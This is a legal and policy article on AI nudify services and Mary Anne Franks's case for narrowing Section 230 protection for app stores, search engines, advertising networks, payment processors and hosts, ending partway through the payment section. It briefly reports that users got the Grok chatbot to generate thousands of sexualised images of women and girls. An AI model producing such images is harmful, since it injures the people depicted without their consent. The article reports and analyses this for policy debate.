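# Mary Anne Franks on nudify apps and the companies that enable them

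## What are nudify services, and who is Mary Anne Franks?

Nudify services are apps, websites and bots that use artificial intelligence to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake image of that person naked or in a sexual scene. Some researchers call them undressing apps. The images are a kind of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images, real or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Nudify services need app stores, payment processors, search engines, hosting providers and advertising networks to reach customers and collect payment. These intermediaries do not make the images, and most of their business has nothing to do with such images.

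Mary Anne Franks, an American law professor, has spent much of her career studying when companies should be held responsible for harm that others do through their services. She has written and testified about fake sexual images, but most of her argument concerns online intermediaries in general. It centers on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that often protects them from liability.

### How a nudify service works

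Until recently, making a convincing fake nude took skill. The word "deepfake" came into wide use in 2017, when a Reddit user of that name put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Early face-swapping programs were hard to use, and their results were uneven. Large image-generating models changed that in the 2020s. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that a user with no technical training can now upload one picture, from a yearbook or a social media page, and have an "undressed" version within minutes.

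The software replaces the clothes in a photograph with an invented body, using a model that has learned what naked bodies look like from large collections of images. The results reflect the bias of those collections. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia Journalism School, examined 29 undressing apps. Bernard (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* that all 29 could produce explicit images of women, but only 12 could do so for men. The others added female sex characteristics to photographs of men.

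In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 popular sites screen by screen. For ethical reasons, they did not upload anyone's picture, so the study covers what the sites advertise and not the quality of the images they produce. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and half offered to depict the person in a sexual act. The sites did little to limit users to pictures of themselves or of willing partners. Only half said the user should have the subject's consent, and fewer asked the user to confirm it.

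Most services let new users try them before paying. Williams found a free trial or free tier on 26 of the 29 apps she studied, and about two thirds gave users discounts or credits for recruiting others. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 sites, found that users typically get one to five free images and then buy credits or a subscription at roughly $10 to $20 a month.

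To see how the other companies are involved, suppose Tom wants to turn a holiday photograph that his colleague Anna posted online into a nude picture of her. He starts with a search engine, which gives him links to nudify services and to articles that rank them. According to the Institute, unpaid search results brought a quarter of all visits to the ten busiest nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026; a little over half were direct visits, with no search or link in between. Tom might also have come across a service without looking for it, through an advertising network that shows its promotions to people scrolling through something else. Meta has committed to keeping such promotions off its platforms, yet the Institute found more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram from April to July 2025.

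If the service is an app, Tom gets it from an app store, which makes it easy to install and reassures him with a familiar brand. Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, but the Tech Transparency Project reports in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) that it could download dozens of them using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy. If the service is a website, a hosting provider keeps it online and delivers its pages to Tom's browser.

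Tom uploads Anna's photograph, uses up his free credits and buys more. A payment processor makes the sale possible by moving his money to the people who run the service. When the Institute looked more closely at 28 sites, it found card options that looked like ordinary checkouts but ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for the card companies to identify the merchant and cut it off. A few minutes later Tom has a realistic nude of Anna, who knows nothing about it. He can keep it, send it to the office group chat or threaten her with it.

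One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, runs a search engine, an app store, an advertising network and a payment service. The 11 categories of technology that Ding and colleagues count also include the datasets and models the services are built on, and the forums and social networks where the images circulate. In December 2025 users of the social network X got Grok, the general-purpose chatbot that xAI has built into the site, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Because xAI's own tool made the images, the company is closer to a nudify service than to an app store in this case.

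How much blame the intermediaries deserve depends partly on how much they know. The Institute saw no evidence that the mainstream payment and infrastructure companies knew what these customers were selling. Apple, Google and Meta are harder to excuse on grounds of ignorance, because they have rules against nudify apps and so know at least that the apps exist.

### Franks's work

Franks holds a chair in intellectual property, technology and civil rights law at George Washington University Law School, which she joined in 2023 after 13 years at the University of Miami. She is also president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that fights image-based sexual abuse and runs a helpline for victims. According to her curriculum vitae, she has worked with CCRI since 2013 and been its president since 2018.

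Mary Anne Franks drafted the first model criminal statute on the nonconsensual distribution of intimate imagery in 2013, according to her George Washington University Law School faculty page. A model statute is a text that legislatures can adopt or adapt. *'Revenge Porn' Reform*, Franks's own account of the campaign, describes her draft as the template for numerous state laws and for the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, a 2016 federal bill that Congress did not pass. She was later the reporter, in effect the lead drafter, for a 2018 act on civil remedies from the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model legislation for the states. She also advises state and federal legislators and large technology platforms.

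This work began with authentic pictures, typically posted by a former partner, and later expanded to fabricated ones. CCRI proposed the term "digital forgery" for these in 2019. In her *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* to a House subcommittee in March 2024, Franks argued that labeling such an image as fake should not protect whoever distributes it, because the people depicted report feeling exposed and humiliated with or without the label. She said that a forger no longer needed a collection of pictures of the target, and that for an ordinary person "a single photo will suffice". She added that dozens of new "deepfake porn" apps and web services were launching every month, and that Google and other search engines prominently listed the websites where people shared the output.

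That passage covers nudify services without using the name. Franks singled out only search engines among the five kinds of intermediary, and she did not say what an app store or a card company should do. She mainly asked for a federal law making it a crime to distribute sexually explicit digital forgeries. She backed one bill, which CCRI had worked on with Representative Joe Morelle, because it combined criminal and civil penalties. Her reasons were mostly about deterrence. She argued that people fear prison more than a lawsuit and that many victims cannot afford to sue. She also argued that if the conduct were a federal crime, technology platforms could not raise Section 230 as a defence.

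### Section 230

The main effect of Section 230 of the Communications Act, a federal telecommunications law, comes from a single sentence, subsection (c)(1). It forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that another party provided. The section's title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, barely reflects this effect.

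The most important word in subsection (c)(1) is "publisher." In ordinary defamation law, a newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter can be liable along with the reader because it published the words. Subsection (c)(1) removes that kind of liability online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that defends the law, explains the reasoning in its *Section 230* (2023): people should answer for their own statements and generally not for those of others, and Congress protected the services that carry users' speech because that speech depends on them.

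The broad definition of an interactive computer service covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, as well as providers of software that searches, stores, organises or displays content. Search engines and web hosts easily fit this definition, but it is less clear that card networks do.

Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company that meets this definition for a piece of content cannot use (c)(1) to escape liability for that content, because it is no longer someone else's. Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting access in good faith to material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. An app store that removes a nudify app therefore has a defence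 if the developer sues.

Suppose a user of a neighbourhood forum names a local dentist and falsely claims she steals painkillers from patients, and she loses half her practice. She can sue the user, who created the post. She cannot recover damages from the forum for carrying it, although the forum's owner may be easier to find and better able to pay, because that would treat the forum as the publisher of the user's words. A neighbour who merely forwards the post is also protected, since (c)(1) covers users as well as providers. But if the forum's editor adds a headline repeating the accusation, the forum has created its own content and the dentist can sue over the headline. If the forum deletes the post, the user has no good claim against the forum for doing so.

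Brannon and Holmes (2021) make the same distinction in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. The law generally bars liability for a third party's information, but not for information the service itself developed or for activities unrelated to third-party content. Even where Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff still has to prove her case. Without the statute, the dentist would have to show that the forum had committed defamation, and Anna would need a law that makes it wrongful to host, list or process payments for the service Tom used.

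Under subsection (e), Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody can be liable under a state law that is inconsistent with it, and there is no general exception for state crimes. This is Franks's technical reason for wanting a federal statute. A state law based on her model can punish the person who distributes an image, but an intermediary may still be able to invoke Section 230 against it. An intermediary has no such defence against a federal prosecution, and Congress has since created a federal crime for NCII in the Take It Down Act of 2025. However, the exception for federal criminal law only preserves the enforcement of criminal statutes by prosecutors, and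 gives a victim no civil claim of her own.

Lawyers often call this protection "immunity", but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. The distinction matters because a defendant that is immune from suit can get out of a case before it becomes expensive. In *section 230*, Techdirt's running commentary on the law, Masnick and Beadon present early dismissal as the statute's real benefit and criticise the court for taking it away.

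Anna's position is less clear than the dentist's. If she finds out what Tom did, she can sue him, though he may have little money and the image may already have spread. She could try the makers of the service next. Their software produced the picture, so they would struggle to argue that they were only carrying someone else's content. But Anna may never learn who they are. Registration records concealed the owners of 144 of the 181 sites in the Institute's survey. The Institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. It found none that was simply registered in one country that requires transparent ownership. One of the busiest services had a company at a residential address in Norwich, England, another registration in Belize, and terms of service under Estonian law.

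The intermediaries are much easier to find. Cloudflare, a large American company, delivered pages for 104 of those 181 sites, and the big app stores, search engines and card networks all have public addresses, legal departments and the money to pay a judgment. Any of them could also cut a service off, which a damages award against Tom would not do. Can Anna or a prosecutor hold such a company responsible for its part, or does Section 230 prevent that?

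## Why does Franks think Section 230 protects intermediaries too much?

Section 230 does block many such claims, and Franks blames the courts for that more than she blames Congress. She made her case to a House subcommittee in 2021 (*Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*), to a Senate subcommittee in March 2023 (*Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*), and to the House in April 2024 (*Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, misdated 2023 on its cover). None of the three testimonies discusses nudify services. In 2021 and 2023 she asked Congress to make harmful digital forgeries a crime, but her argument about Section 230 covers online intermediaries in general. Her usual examples are illegal gun sales, sex-trafficking advertisements and terrorist propaganda.

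### The Good Samaritan argument

Franks begins with the heading of subsection (c), which refers to protection for "'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material". In the parable, a priest and a Levite walk past a man robbers left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to help. American law generally doesn't require bystanders to rescue anyone. But someone who tries to help takes on a duty of care and may have to pay if the rescue goes wrong, so the Samaritan would face a legal risk that the priest would avoid. Every state now has a statute protecting volunteers from such claims.

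In Franks's account, two court decisions had created the same problem online. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early internet service, was not liable for a defamatory post on one of its forums, because it did not screen posts and so had no notice of the defamation. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, another early service, could be liable because it did screen posts, which made it a publisher. The safest policy for a service was therefore not to screen posts at all. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overrule the Prodigy decision. Franks concludes that the law's central provision is (c)(2), which protects services that remove material in good faith.

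On this reading, (c)(1) only stops a plaintiff with a defamation or similar claim from treating a service as the publisher of a post merely for giving people access to it. Most courts have instead treated (c)(1) as a nearly complete bar to claims over third-party content, regardless of how the service handled it. A service that removes abusive posts gets no more protection than one that ignores them, or one that solicits them and makes money from them. Franks calls the result a "Bad Samaritan law". In her 2021 testimony, she compared the worst services to a person who charges admission to see a gunshot victim's body.

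An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, also concludes that courts have applied Section 230 far more broadly than lawmakers intended, though it finds the statute ambiguous. The wording of the law is harder to reconcile with Franks's view. Subsection (c)(2) requires good faith, but (c)(1) has no such condition, and Congress could easily have added one. Congress also declared a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", which fits broad protection better than protection as a reward for good behaviour.

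### What a bookseller has to know

The word "publisher" gives Franks a better textual argument. At common law, a publisher such as a newspaper could be liable even if nobody there had noticed the defamatory statement. A distributor, such as a bookshop, library or news dealer, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory.

If a bookshop sells a memoir that falsely accuses a doctor of fraud, it isn't liable to the doctor as long as the owner has no reason to suspect the book. If the doctor then sends proof that the accusation is false and the owner keeps selling the book, the shop can be liable as a distributor. Congress wrote "publisher or speaker" in Section 230 but not "distributor". Franks thinks Congress left that word out deliberately. On her reading, an online service with the same knowledge as the bookseller would face the same liability.

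The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading in 1997. Shortly after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at a number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for acting too slowly, arguing that it was a distributor that had notice of the posts. Wilkinson (1997), writing for the court in *Zeran v. America Online*, held that distributors are a kind of publisher with a different standard of liability, so Section 230 protected AOL as well. He reasoned that once AOL had notice, it had to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's job.

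Wilkinson also had practical reasons. If any complaint could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgement about it, across an enormous number of posts. Since it risked liability only for keeping a post, it would tend to delete whatever people complained about, true or false. It would also have a reason to stop looking for bad posts, because finding one would give it the knowledge that could make it liable. This is a problem for Franks's Good Samaritan argument, because liability based on knowledge could discourage the screening that she says Congress wanted.

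Franks traces the courts' broad reading of the law to *Zeran*. Where courts follow it, a complaint from Anna, however well documented, does not by itself remove an intermediary's protection against being treated as a publisher. That reading is still contested. In a March 2026 Supreme Court brief in *Doe v. Twitter*, a case about child sexual abuse material, Senator Josh Hawley argued that Congress removed publisher liability but never abolished distributor liability (Hawley 2026).

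### The incentive to do nothing

The rest of Franks's case is economic. She borrows a point from Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who observed in 2003 that precautions cost a service money and drive away some paying customers. If the law protects the service with or without precautions, we should expect the service to take none. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else bears the loss. Franks adds that this protection punishes responsible companies, which pay for safety while careless competitors save the money.

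Franks sees no reason to treat technology companies differently from everyone else. A hospital can be liable for a botched operation, and a bar that serves an obviously drunk customer can be liable for the crash he causes on the way home. Though the customer was driving, the bar helped create the danger and took money for doing so. Franks calls this principle "collective responsibility" and thinks it matters more online, where the person who did the harm is often impossible to find, as in Anna's case.

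The incentive argument can be taken too far, because companies sometimes act without a threat of liability. By CCRI's own account, all the large platforms have banned NCII, evidently in part because of publicity and pressure from advocates. But a ban is easier to announce than to enforce, and Apple and Google have not kept nudify apps out of their stores despite their own rules. This may be because they have little to lose from weak enforcement, or because the apps are difficult to spot.

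### Guns, speech and design

Franks tested part of her theory in court in *Daniel v. Armslist*. According to a summary by Hamilton Consulting, Radcliffe Haughton, who was legally barred from owning a firearm, found a seller through Armslist, a website for gun advertisements. He used the gun in a mass shooting that killed Zina Daniel Haughton and others. Her daughter Yasmeen sued Armslist, which argued that it had only published another person's advertisement.

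Franks was one of five law professors who joined the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's brief to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in support of the daughter. They argued that Congress wanted to protect political debate, culture and education, and that putting gun sellers in touch with people barred from owning guns serves none of these. A broker who arranged the same sale in a car park would have no special defence.

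They also denied that such a website is a neutral conduit. Companies design their services to collect, sort and reuse what people give them, and often know that a design will attract illegal uses. A lawsuit about the design is therefore about the company's own choices. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative argued that better design was possible, citing its work since 2014 with Facebook, Twitter and Google, which had led to reporting systems, changes to search results and software that recognises copies of a known image.

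The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2019, ruling that Section 230 barred the claims, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, as Bloomberg Law's *Armslist Online Gun Sale Case Won't Get Supreme Court Review* (2019) reported. Claims about harmful platforms have since had more success. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw it out, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. Even if Meta wins, a claim of this kind has reached a verdict, which is hard to reconcile with Franks's description of the immunity as essentially unconditional.

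The distinction between speech and commerce matters for nudify services because a card payment looks much more like the gun sale than like a forum post. Franks lists "credit card transactions" among the things Section 230 shields even though they are not protected speech. She was not discussing payments for fake nudes, but her argument would also apply to them.

### Her amendments

Franks would rewrite Section 230(c)(1) itself rather than have Congress add exceptions one harm at a time, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018. She says that any list of exceptions leaves out some victims, ranks one kind of suffering above another and needs constant updating. The 2023 and 2024 testimonies propose the same wording, which differs significantly from the 2021 draft.

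| | Current law | 2021 draft | 2023 and 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (c)(1) covers | "information" | "speech protected by the First Amendment" | "speech" |
| Where the material comes from | "provided by another information content provider" | "wholly provided by another information content provider" | "wholly provided by another information content provider" |
| Who loses protection through their own role | No express exclusion | Anyone who "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from this speech" | Anyone who "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from the speech" |
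| Who loses protection by failing to act | No express exclusion | Anyone who "manifests deliberate indifference to unlawful material or conduct" | Anyone who "exhibits deliberate indifference to harm caused by that speech" |

Replacing "information" with "speech" would make a company show that a case is about speech before it could use (c)(1), which a payment processor would struggle to do. The 2021 wording goes much further and would leave very little immunity, because the First Amendment generally does not protect defamation. In the dentist's case, the forum would lose its protection if the false accusation gave her a good claim, and would keep it mainly if the post was lawful and she would have lost anyway. Plain "speech" looks milder, but Franks explained it in 2023 by saying that companies could no longer assume their content was "protected speech", so a court might read the two drafts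 the same way.

All three testimonies would also exclude from protection anyone who earns revenue from the speech, which could include intermediaries. If Tom buys his credits inside an app, the app store may take a commission. A payment processor charges a fee, and an advertising network charges for showing the promotion that brought him there. It is debatable whether this revenue comes "from the speech", since Tom is paying for software and not for something a person has said. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to earning revenue. If it does, a company that did not know what it was earning money from might keep its protection.

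If it does not, the exclusion could remove immunity from most large platforms, because they earn money by showing advertisements beside what their users post. That includes the platforms that work hardest to remove abuse. A revenue test would treat them like sites that depend on abuse for their income, erasing the difference between good and bad Samaritans on which Franks's argument rests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) drew the line elsewhere in the 2016 federal bill on NCII. The bill would have applied to an intermediary only if it "intentionally promotes or solicits" the images, in order to spare companies that made good-faith efforts. CCRI notes that Facebook and Twitter supported it. A criminal law needs a stricter standard than an exception to immunity does, but the bill matched Franks's principle better than the revenue test does.

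Deliberate indifference is the most promising of her changes. It means, roughly, knowing of unlawful conduct and failing to respond reasonably, though neither draft defines it. It would bring back something close to the bookseller's position. An app store would lose its protection if it ignored a detailed report about a nudify app, but not if it had never heard of the app. The 2021 draft concerns "unlawful" material, while the later one concerns "harm", which lawful speech can also cause. But under the 2021 draft an indifferent company would lose all of Section 230's protections, including those for removing material, while the later draft affects only (c)(1).

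### Grok and the maker of the image

Franks thinks someone can sue the company behind Grok under current law. In 2026 she told The Politic, for *Undressed by Algorithm*, that the user's prompt and the AI both contribute to a sexualised image, and that "some kind of contribution or development" by the company is enough for it to lose Section 230's protection. She thought Grok easily met that test. Her argument relies on the words "in part" in the statute's definition of an information content provider.

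Others share her view. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, told Gizmodo that it does not cover what chatbots generate, and many legal scholars agree, according to Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026). American courts had not settled the question as of January 2026 (Swift, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, 2026).

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, blamed the users, who did choose the photographs and give the instructions. That defence is weaker for a dedicated nudify service. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 case about a flatmate-matching website, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Tom's holiday photograph of Anna was lawful, and the software added the nudity that makes the result abusive.

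The app store, by contrast, did not create the image, even in part. It listed the app, delivered it to Tom's phone and perhaps took a share of his money, but it never handled Anna's photograph or helped generate the new one. Any recommendation the store wrote would be its own content, like the forum editor's headline about the dentist, but a legal claim about the recommendation would not cover the image. To hold the store liable for the image, Franks needs a court to accept the distinction she drew in *Armslist*, or Congress to adopt something like her amendments.

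Even the maker is not automatically liable when Section 230 does not apply. Franks called what US law prohibits in the Grok case "pretty murky", according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). One of her doubts was whether the images counted as actual nudity.

### Would services remove lawful speech?

Matthew Wood of Free Press, a group that campaigns on media and internet policy, defended the immunity at the same 2021 hearing where Franks attacked it. Other defenders hold very different political views. The libertarian Cato Institute expects weaker protection to make platforms delete lawful speech, drop features or leave markets, and to help large companies that can afford the legal costs. In *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, Doctorow (2026) has little sympathy for those companies, but he too fears that legal threats would hit small, well-run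 communities hardest.

Franks replies that "absence of immunity is not the same thing as the presence of liability". A bystander who ignores a robbery gets no Good Samaritan protection, but that does not make him guilty of the robbery. To be liable, he has to do something more, such as selling photographs of the victim. She is right about the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Supreme Court unanimously held that recommending Islamic State content did not make Twitter liable in connection with a terrorist attack. The Court did not rely on Section 230 to reach that result.

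This refutes the claim that reform would make services responsible for everything their users post. It does much less to answer the fear that services would remove too much, because a lawsuit can be expensive even for a service that wins. Suppose the accusation against the dentist is true, but her lawyer writes to the forum's owner anyway. The owner may have to pay for a defence if he leaves the post up, but he pays nothing if he deletes it, because (c)(2) protects him. He will probably delete it, and patients will lose a warning they needed. Something similar happened in 2018, when Craigslist closed its American personals section as Congress passed the sex-trafficking exception.

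Franks anticipates this objection and points to other industries. She says carmakers still make cars, and newspapers and broadcasters still publish controversial material even though people can sue them for defamation. But a newspaper chooses what it prints and can check it first, while the owner of a forum with a million posts cannot check each one beforehand and gains little from any single post.

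Franks and her critics also disagree about whether more litigation, which both sides expect, would be a good thing. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects to the court's August decision because a company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 can no longer appeal immediately and must first go through a long and costly case. Franks sees value in long cases because they force companies to hand over internal documents, which can inform legislators and the public even if the plaintiff loses.

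Her strongest reply is that the present system also silences people. Targets of abuse close their accounts, journalists avoid certain subjects and some people decide not to run for office. Any estimate of the speech lost through reform has to be weighed against the speech that abuse already suppresses. Neither Franks nor her critics can say which loss is larger, and the answer probably depends on the rule adopted. A narrow test of deliberate indifference to unlawful conduct would give services fewer reasons to delete lawful posts than a test based on revenue.

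The harm from removing too much also depends on the company. An app store that reacts too quickly to a complaint about a nudify app might remove a harmless photo editor, which would hurt its developer but do little harm to public debate. A hosting provider that makes the same mistake could take down an entire website, including everything its users have written there.

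## What does her argument imply for app stores, payment processors, search engines, hosts and advertisers?

The answer depends mainly on Franks's test of deliberate indifference, which is based on what a company knew and whether it responded reasonably. She has connected her general argument to fake sexual images at least once, in a March 2024 House statement that listed Section 230 reform among the responses to AI-made sexual abuse. She wrote there that reform should "reward tech industry recklessness", an obvious slip for the opposite. She did not go through the intermediaries one by one. Apart from her remarks on search engines, the conclusions below are not hers but come from applying her test to evidence that mostly appeared later.

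Under the test in her 2021 draft, a nudify app may not count as "unlawful" until somebody shares a picture. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, but whether it is illegal to make a fake nude of someone and keep it depends on the state. Her later draft avoids this problem by using the word "harm".

### Search engines

When Franks complained to the House about search engines, she relied partly on a test that NBC News published in January 2024. With safe-search filters off, NBC searched for the names of 36 famous women together with the word "deepfakes". The top results included fake pornographic images or links to fake videos for 34 of the names on Google and 35 on Bing.

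That test is almost three years old, and it measured how easily people could find existing fake pictures of celebrities, not tools for making new ones. Google announced in July 2024 that it would rank explicit fakes lower in searches for a person's name. The best recent figure for the tools comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which traced a quarter of visits to the busiest nudify sites to unpaid search. Some of those visitors probably searched for a service they already knew, so the share who discovered one through a search engine would be smaller.

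In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to the main search companies about these tools. They pointed out that search engines already show warnings or redirect people who look up subjects such as suicide methods, and asked for similar measures when people search for these tools. After that letter, a search company could hardly claim not to know about the general problem. It can also recognise many of the searches, since a query such as "undress app" makes the user's purpose fairly clear.

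Google and Apple have blocked the most obvious search terms in their app stores, at least for young teenagers. It would be a mistake for search engines to block the same terms on the open web, because a mother whose daughter has been targeted may type the same words as someone looking for a nudify app. Ranking the services below news reports and advice for victims would be a reasonable response and would do less damage. Under Franks's test, a search engine that ranked results this way but missed a new site would keep its legal protection, while one that kept listing a site after a detailed complaint could lose it.

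### App stores

In her 2024 statement, Franks criticises apps, including mainstream ones that can make sexual images of people without their consent, but not the stores that distribute them. The best evidence about the stores comes from the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies. It published three studies in 2026: *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October. Its staff gave each app AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist and asked it to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body.

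| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff found the apps | Searches such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 search terms | First 15 results for 14 search terms, using four accounts for a 13-year-old boy |
| Apps counted | 55 on Google and 47 on Apple, with 38 on both | 20 of 49 on Google and 18 of 46 on Apple | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
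| Revenue of the apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The October totals do not mean the business grew thirtyfold in six months, because the new search terms included "AI video generator" and "AI photo editor", which bring up popular general-purpose apps. Those apps' revenue includes money from customers who never undressed anyone. The 135 apps in October had earned an average of $29 million each, compared with a few million in April. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the October count included apps that only put people in bikinis or lingerie, although the earlier studies counted some of those too.

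These sums are also the apps' revenue, not the stores' share. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, confuses the two when she writes that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion. The stores take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, and often 15 percent for smaller developers. If customers paid the whole $122 million in the April study through the stores, Apple and Google together received about $18 million to $37 million over the apps' lifetimes.

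The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income may explain why the stores have been lax. But $37 million is very little to companies of this size, and a scandal could easily cost them more. Franks's moral hazard argument, that neglect persists because it costs the stores almost nothing, fits the figures better.

Apple and Google both acted when someone gave them a list of apps. After the January study, Apple removed 27 apps by the Tech Transparency Project's count, and Google removed 31. After the April study, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. A store that investigates the apps named to it and removes the offending ones is not indifferent to those apps, even if it should have found them itself.

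The stores' own promotion of nudify apps is harder to defend than missing one bad app among millions, because a store has much more control over what its own search box recommends. In three of the April searches on Apple's store, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. When a tester had typed only "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more nudify apps. Apple's search suggestions led the Tech Transparency Project to nine nudify apps and Google's led it to two. Both companies had already learned of the problem from the January study.

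But some apps in these studies are borderline. In January, Collart, an image and video generator, turned a picture of a clothed woman into a video of her undressing in the street. Google's store was advertising Collart in April, but by then the app would no longer undress the test figure and would only put her in a red bikini. The Tech Transparency Project considers that a violation of Google's rule against apps that degrade people. The lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app with bikini templates, said that Google had investigated it after the January study and found that it followed the rules. If that is right, Google disagreed with a complaint rather than ignoring it. Franks's test would need to allow for such disagreements, because otherwise stores would have to delete every app that a campaigner listed.

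In most cases, though, the complaint is easy to check. An employee with a phone and an artificial photograph can find out in a few minutes whether an app undresses people. This does not require the kind of legal judgement that worried Judge Wilkinson in *Zeran*.

That check fails if the app behaves differently for the employee. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites built to do this. Gangwar (2026) summarises the findings in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. The apps looked like language tutors, workout coaches or editors for pet photographs. Once installed, each contacted a server that could unlock a hidden deepfake generator. One trigger appeared to be downloading the app straight after clicking an explicit advertisement on a Meta platform. Someone who found the same app by browsing the store might see only the language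 lessons.

Apple said that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had added pornographic content afterwards. On that account, Apple did not know what these apps did when it approved them, so the approval should not count against it under Franks's test. The test would instead apply to what Apple did next, which was to remove 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Once a store knows about the trick, it can retest apps after approval and look for others that use the same server or developer. Three senators asked both stores about this and doubted whether the companies could identify repeat offenders or monitor apps they had already approved, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

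Apple had tightened its rules shortly before WIRED's report. Until October 2026, it relied on general bans on "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and content that was "just plain creepy". Google's policy already named apps that claim to undress people. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple to comment on its October study, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and strengthened its rule against hidden features. Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones, so if Tom has already installed one, removing it from the store doesn't help Anna.

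### Advertising networks

An advertising network can often learn more about an app than the app store can. The disguised apps hid their purpose from the store, but their operators had to reveal it in advertisements to attract customers. A network can also review each advertisement before running it and is paid to run it, which makes it more like a newspaper than a forum.

Meta has banned ads for nudify services and announced in June 2025 that it was building technology to detect them. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, an audit from September 2026, counted 11,336 on Meta's platforms since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent, but many had reached users by then. Just over half of the ads (5,909) promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

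On Franks's test, this is stronger evidence than anything in the app-store studies. Meta knew about these particular sites and publishers, and checking new advertisements against a list of known offenders is an ordinary precaution. Meta says in its defence that criminals keep changing their tactics to get past its checks, and they do. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes a network of about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, as one method that sellers of these images and their affiliates have used to promote their sites. But evasion explains much less about an advertisement for a website that Meta already knew about.

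Meta sometimes knows who is placing the advertisements. The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026) covers another Tech Transparency Project investigation, which traced about 7,600 advertisements to GatherOne, a Beijing agency that Meta has authorised to place advertising for Chinese companies. Meta could suspend GatherOne, which would be much easier to discipline than thousands of disposable accounts. If Meta kept accepting nudify advertisements from the agency after the report, "deliberate indifference" would be a fair description.

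Removing most of the advertisements counts in Meta's favour. Franks's drafts do not specify whether a response can be reasonable when it catches six in seven of them but often comes too late and misses known offenders, so a court would have to decide.

### Payment processors

Franks's March 2024 statement names card companies only in a footnote, in the headline of an NBC report that begins "Found through Google, bought with Visa and Mastercard". She cites the report only to support her mention of a website for fake pornography. Her general objection to Section 230's protection of credit card transactions is more relevant.

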